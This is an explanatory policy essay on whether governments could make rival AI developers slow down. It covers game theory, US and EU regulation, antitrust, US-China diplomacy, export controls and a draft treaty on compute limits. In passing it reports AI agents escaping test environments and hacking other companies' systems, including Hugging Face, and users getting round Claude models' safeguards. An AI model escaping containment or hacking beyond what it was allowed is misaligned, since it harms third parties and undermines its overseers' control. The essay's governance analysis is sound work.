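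Westover has the better argument on that question. An auditor who relied on a model's good behaviour could approve a dangerous one, and a limit of 1% a month would mean little if the estimates varied from 0.1% to 10%. But a compute cap only postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to use a model that could be dangerous. Even a company that spends only 15% of its compute on research will eventually train one. Lifland accepts that such decisions will be contentious but still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

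Leicht would use resource limits, safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in sequence. A cap or a waiting period could come early because neither requires a reliable estimate of risk. Auditors could use the time to learn how to judge safety cases. Companies could already start logging their compute, since enforcing a safety rule would also require those records. Without them, a company could follow the rule on the chips it reported and ignore it on the rest.

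## Whether governments could make rival developers slow down together

Competition can keep AI companies racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A government could solve this problem within its own country by making every developer follow the same rule, and several governments together could solve it worldwide. So far they have done much less. The United States relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The European Union can punish companies, but perhaps not for what they do before a model goes on sale. The United States and China have agreed mainly to continue their talks.

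### Why each developer waits for the others

Suppose two developers, A and B, each think the best outcome is for both to slow down and the worst is to slow down alone. The table scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow down, A should slow down too, because that scores 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to continue, A should also continue, because that scores 2 rather than 1. Two developers who would both rather slow down can therefore both continue at full speed. With these scores, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. John Strand, a cybersecurity executive, similarly told TechRadar that slowing down only works for someone who believes "the other guy" will too.

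A joint slowdown is harder to arrange with more rivals. If it works only when everyone joins, and each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%.

Good evidence that rivals are keeping their promises could solve this version of the problem. Such evidence would not be enough if each developer most wanted to pull ahead while the other slowed down. If that outcome scored 5 instead of 3, continuing would be better for each developer whatever the other did. A government could still make slowing down the better choice in every case by imposing a penalty that took 2 points from any developer that continued.

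President Trump seems to see the race with China in this second way. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Someone who believes both things has little reason to want a joint slowdown, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. Better verification would do more to persuade Amodei or Altman, who say they want a slower race.

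### What Washington has asked companies to do

In an executive order on June 2, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order does not let officials approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

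The administration finished its plan for these reviews in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* describes tests of cybersecurity skills, such as finding weaknesses in software or breaking into outside networks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts lower-cost open models.

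These reviews would do little to slow automated research, because they cover a model's release and not its internal use. A test of hacking ability also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up AI research.

The government was more forceful in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that users had got round the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The order shows that Washington can act against a model within days, but it applied to only one company, so it gave Anthropic's rivals an advantage. Developers fear the same result if they slow down alone.

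Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* If one body tested everybody in the same way, each company would have better evidence of how careful its rivals were. But a company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the results. Congress might solve this by giving the body powers similar to those of FINRA, an industry-funded regulator that American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to. FINRA can fine or expel its members. To slow research, Congress would also need to extend the AI body's powers to internal deployment.

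### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

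1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
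4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the accord, nobody outside a company gets the power to stop a model, and the companies make no promise about how fast they will develop new ones. Each company's outside auditor reports to that company's board, so rivals may never learn what the auditor found. The accord could make each company more careful, but it doesn't give any of them much reason to believe the others will slow down.

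Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord's text, laws may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Legal force would let the government punish a company with poor controls, but it would limit the pace of development only if the law also gave somebody the authority to block a model.

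### Competition law

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings carry a legal risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly could be one.

In September, Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of their safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how these statements became evidence. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court. They want triple damages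 and an injunction, and they rely almost entirely on what executives said in public.

The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their AI subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. Some of their evidence looks weak, since Musk's comment that "Dario is right" does little to show a contract. Lehane's confirmation helps them more, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace of development.

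If a court did find an agreement, safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI companies would probably do better to argue that they had agreed on a safety standard that improved their products, and that any delay was a side effect.

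Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need special protection from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

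A broad antitrust exemption seems unwise, since companies could use it to protect deals that had little to do with safety. A narrow one would need to come from Congress to be fully effective, because consumers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

Competition law does not prevent the government from ordering a slowdown. Companies that obey a law have not made a pact with each other, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law together. Companies that want a joint slowdown therefore have a good reason to ask for legislation.

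### Public opinion and the new Congress

Many voters would probably welcome such a law. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

The poll is good evidence of discontent but weak evidence of support for any particular delay. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blame on data centres. Congress could respond to all these complaints without regulating the companies' internal research.

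Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the elections and pro-safety groups did well, though the issue of AI seems to have decided few races.

Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. He said in November that he opposes strong regulation of AI and "won't allow that", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Supporters might avoid a veto by adding a modest measure, such as a duty to report on internal models, to a defence or spending bill that he wanted to sign. A compulsory slowdown would be much harder to pass that way. Another serious incident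 could change his mind, just as concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model led his administration to give up its hands-off approach.

Congress can also investigate without the president's consent. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the evidence about the acceleration of research that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and study it in private if publishing it would help rivals. Legislators would then know more about whether a slowdown was urgent.

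### What the European Union can do

The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2, it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

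The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that such tests fall under the Act's research exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype it never planned to release. The Commission could reply that a test is no longer internal once the agents have broken into another company's servers.

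The Commission's argument seems reasonable for that attack, but it would not help with a model that stayed inside the company and designed its successor. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the EU could do little about automated research until a product of that research went on sale.

Even if the exemption were read narrowly, the Commission might not be able to make companies slow down. Its main threat is to exclude a model from Europe. That might persuade companies to accept inspections, because losing European customers would be expensive. But a company that expected its next model to transform the world economy might give up those customers for a while and continue its research in the United States.

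### China's position

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's government described such calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. This is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer to slow down equally, because Amodei had made a different proposal. His essay warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he supports restricting China's access to chips.

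American and Chinese leaders have described China's wishes differently. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that both countries wanted to leave AI as it was, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House, Xi urged safeguards and said that AI must develop under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). His remark leaves room for negotiation, though it does not commit China to any limit on speed. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

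### What Trump and Xi have agreed

During the September visit, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

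The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese government computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But using a hotline does not require either country to slow AI development. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need to talk regularly.

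Before the November 19 summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to involve humans in any major military action. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

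The Cold War gives some reason for hope. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The largest AI training runs might be comparatively easy to include in an early agreement because they need huge data centres. Research on algorithms is harder to detect, as underground tests were. If Kokotajlo or Cotra is right about the speed of AI progress, however, rival governments don't have nine years to work up to the harder limits.

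### The American lead and export controls

A larger American lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down first. Estimates of the lead vary widely because they measure different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused. Parrack more recently estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, though he has an interest in saying that the administration's chip policy works.

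If the American lead in models is still about six months and China advances at the normal American pace, American companies could delay their progress by about six months before losing the lead, whether they stopped or only slowed down. If they stopped, China would catch up in six months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up in a year, and by then the Americans would have made six months of progress instead of twelve.

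The American advantage in compute would be much smaller if China pooled its chips and American companies did not. If four companies had equal shares of the American total, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as China.

The United States is trying to extend its lead with export controls. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent chips.

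Export controls make it safer for American companies to slow down, and they reduce what China could gain by racing ahead. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, since China has good reason to distrust a proposal for joint restraint from a country trying to keep it behind. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will lose some of its leverage and find it harder to count China's chips, which it would need to do to verify any limit on AI development.

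### An agreement to halt the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues have drafted the kind of agreement a long halt would require. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included almost every country. If only those two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model.

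| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

This limit is strict enough that the agreement would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

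To enforce the limit, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

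The limit of 16 chips makes sense at 2025 efficiency. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24. A secret project of that size could therefore do some unapproved training but could not quickly train a model above the ban's threshold.

Better algorithms would gradually make this limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the 16 chips could train in under two months a model that would take them four years today. After a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take only 10^22, and training it would not require approval. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that reduction would take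 about two years.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research ban would also be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because an idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook.

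### The agreement's weakest points

When Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, they wanted governments to act before AI could automate much of AI research. Otherwise, they warned, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. That problem has since become much more serious. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR thinks AI is the main reason the company's progress has accelerated.

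An inspector might be able to tell that a data centre is running a model rather than training one, but would find it much harder to tell whether the model was answering customers or designing a better algorithm. The inspector might have to read detailed records of the model's work, which could reveal trade secrets or military plans. Inspectors would also learn less from interviewing human researchers if AI agents were doing most of the research.

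A country could also leave the agreement and restart quickly, because its chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

The coalition could fairly easily punish a small country that broke the rules, starting with sanctions and disrupting its AI project if those failed. Neither method would work well against the United States or China. The main deterrent for each would be the other's threat to resume development. That threat would work only if inspectors could discover cheating before the cheater got far ahead, and during an intelligence explosion they might have only weeks to do so.

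An agreement only to slow down could use the same inspections with a higher limit that rose on a fixed schedule. Each country would have less to gain by cheating, because it could already train better models legally. But a higher limit would give each country more capable models to use in secret research. A slowdown might therefore be easier for the two governments to accept, but not much easier to verify.

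Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their full agreement, so they propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust, such as the incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to create. Governments could also start recording where large numbers of AI chips are before agreeing on any limit. This would not slow anyone down, but without this record neither country could trust a later promise to slow down, and compiling it would get harder each year as more chips are produced.
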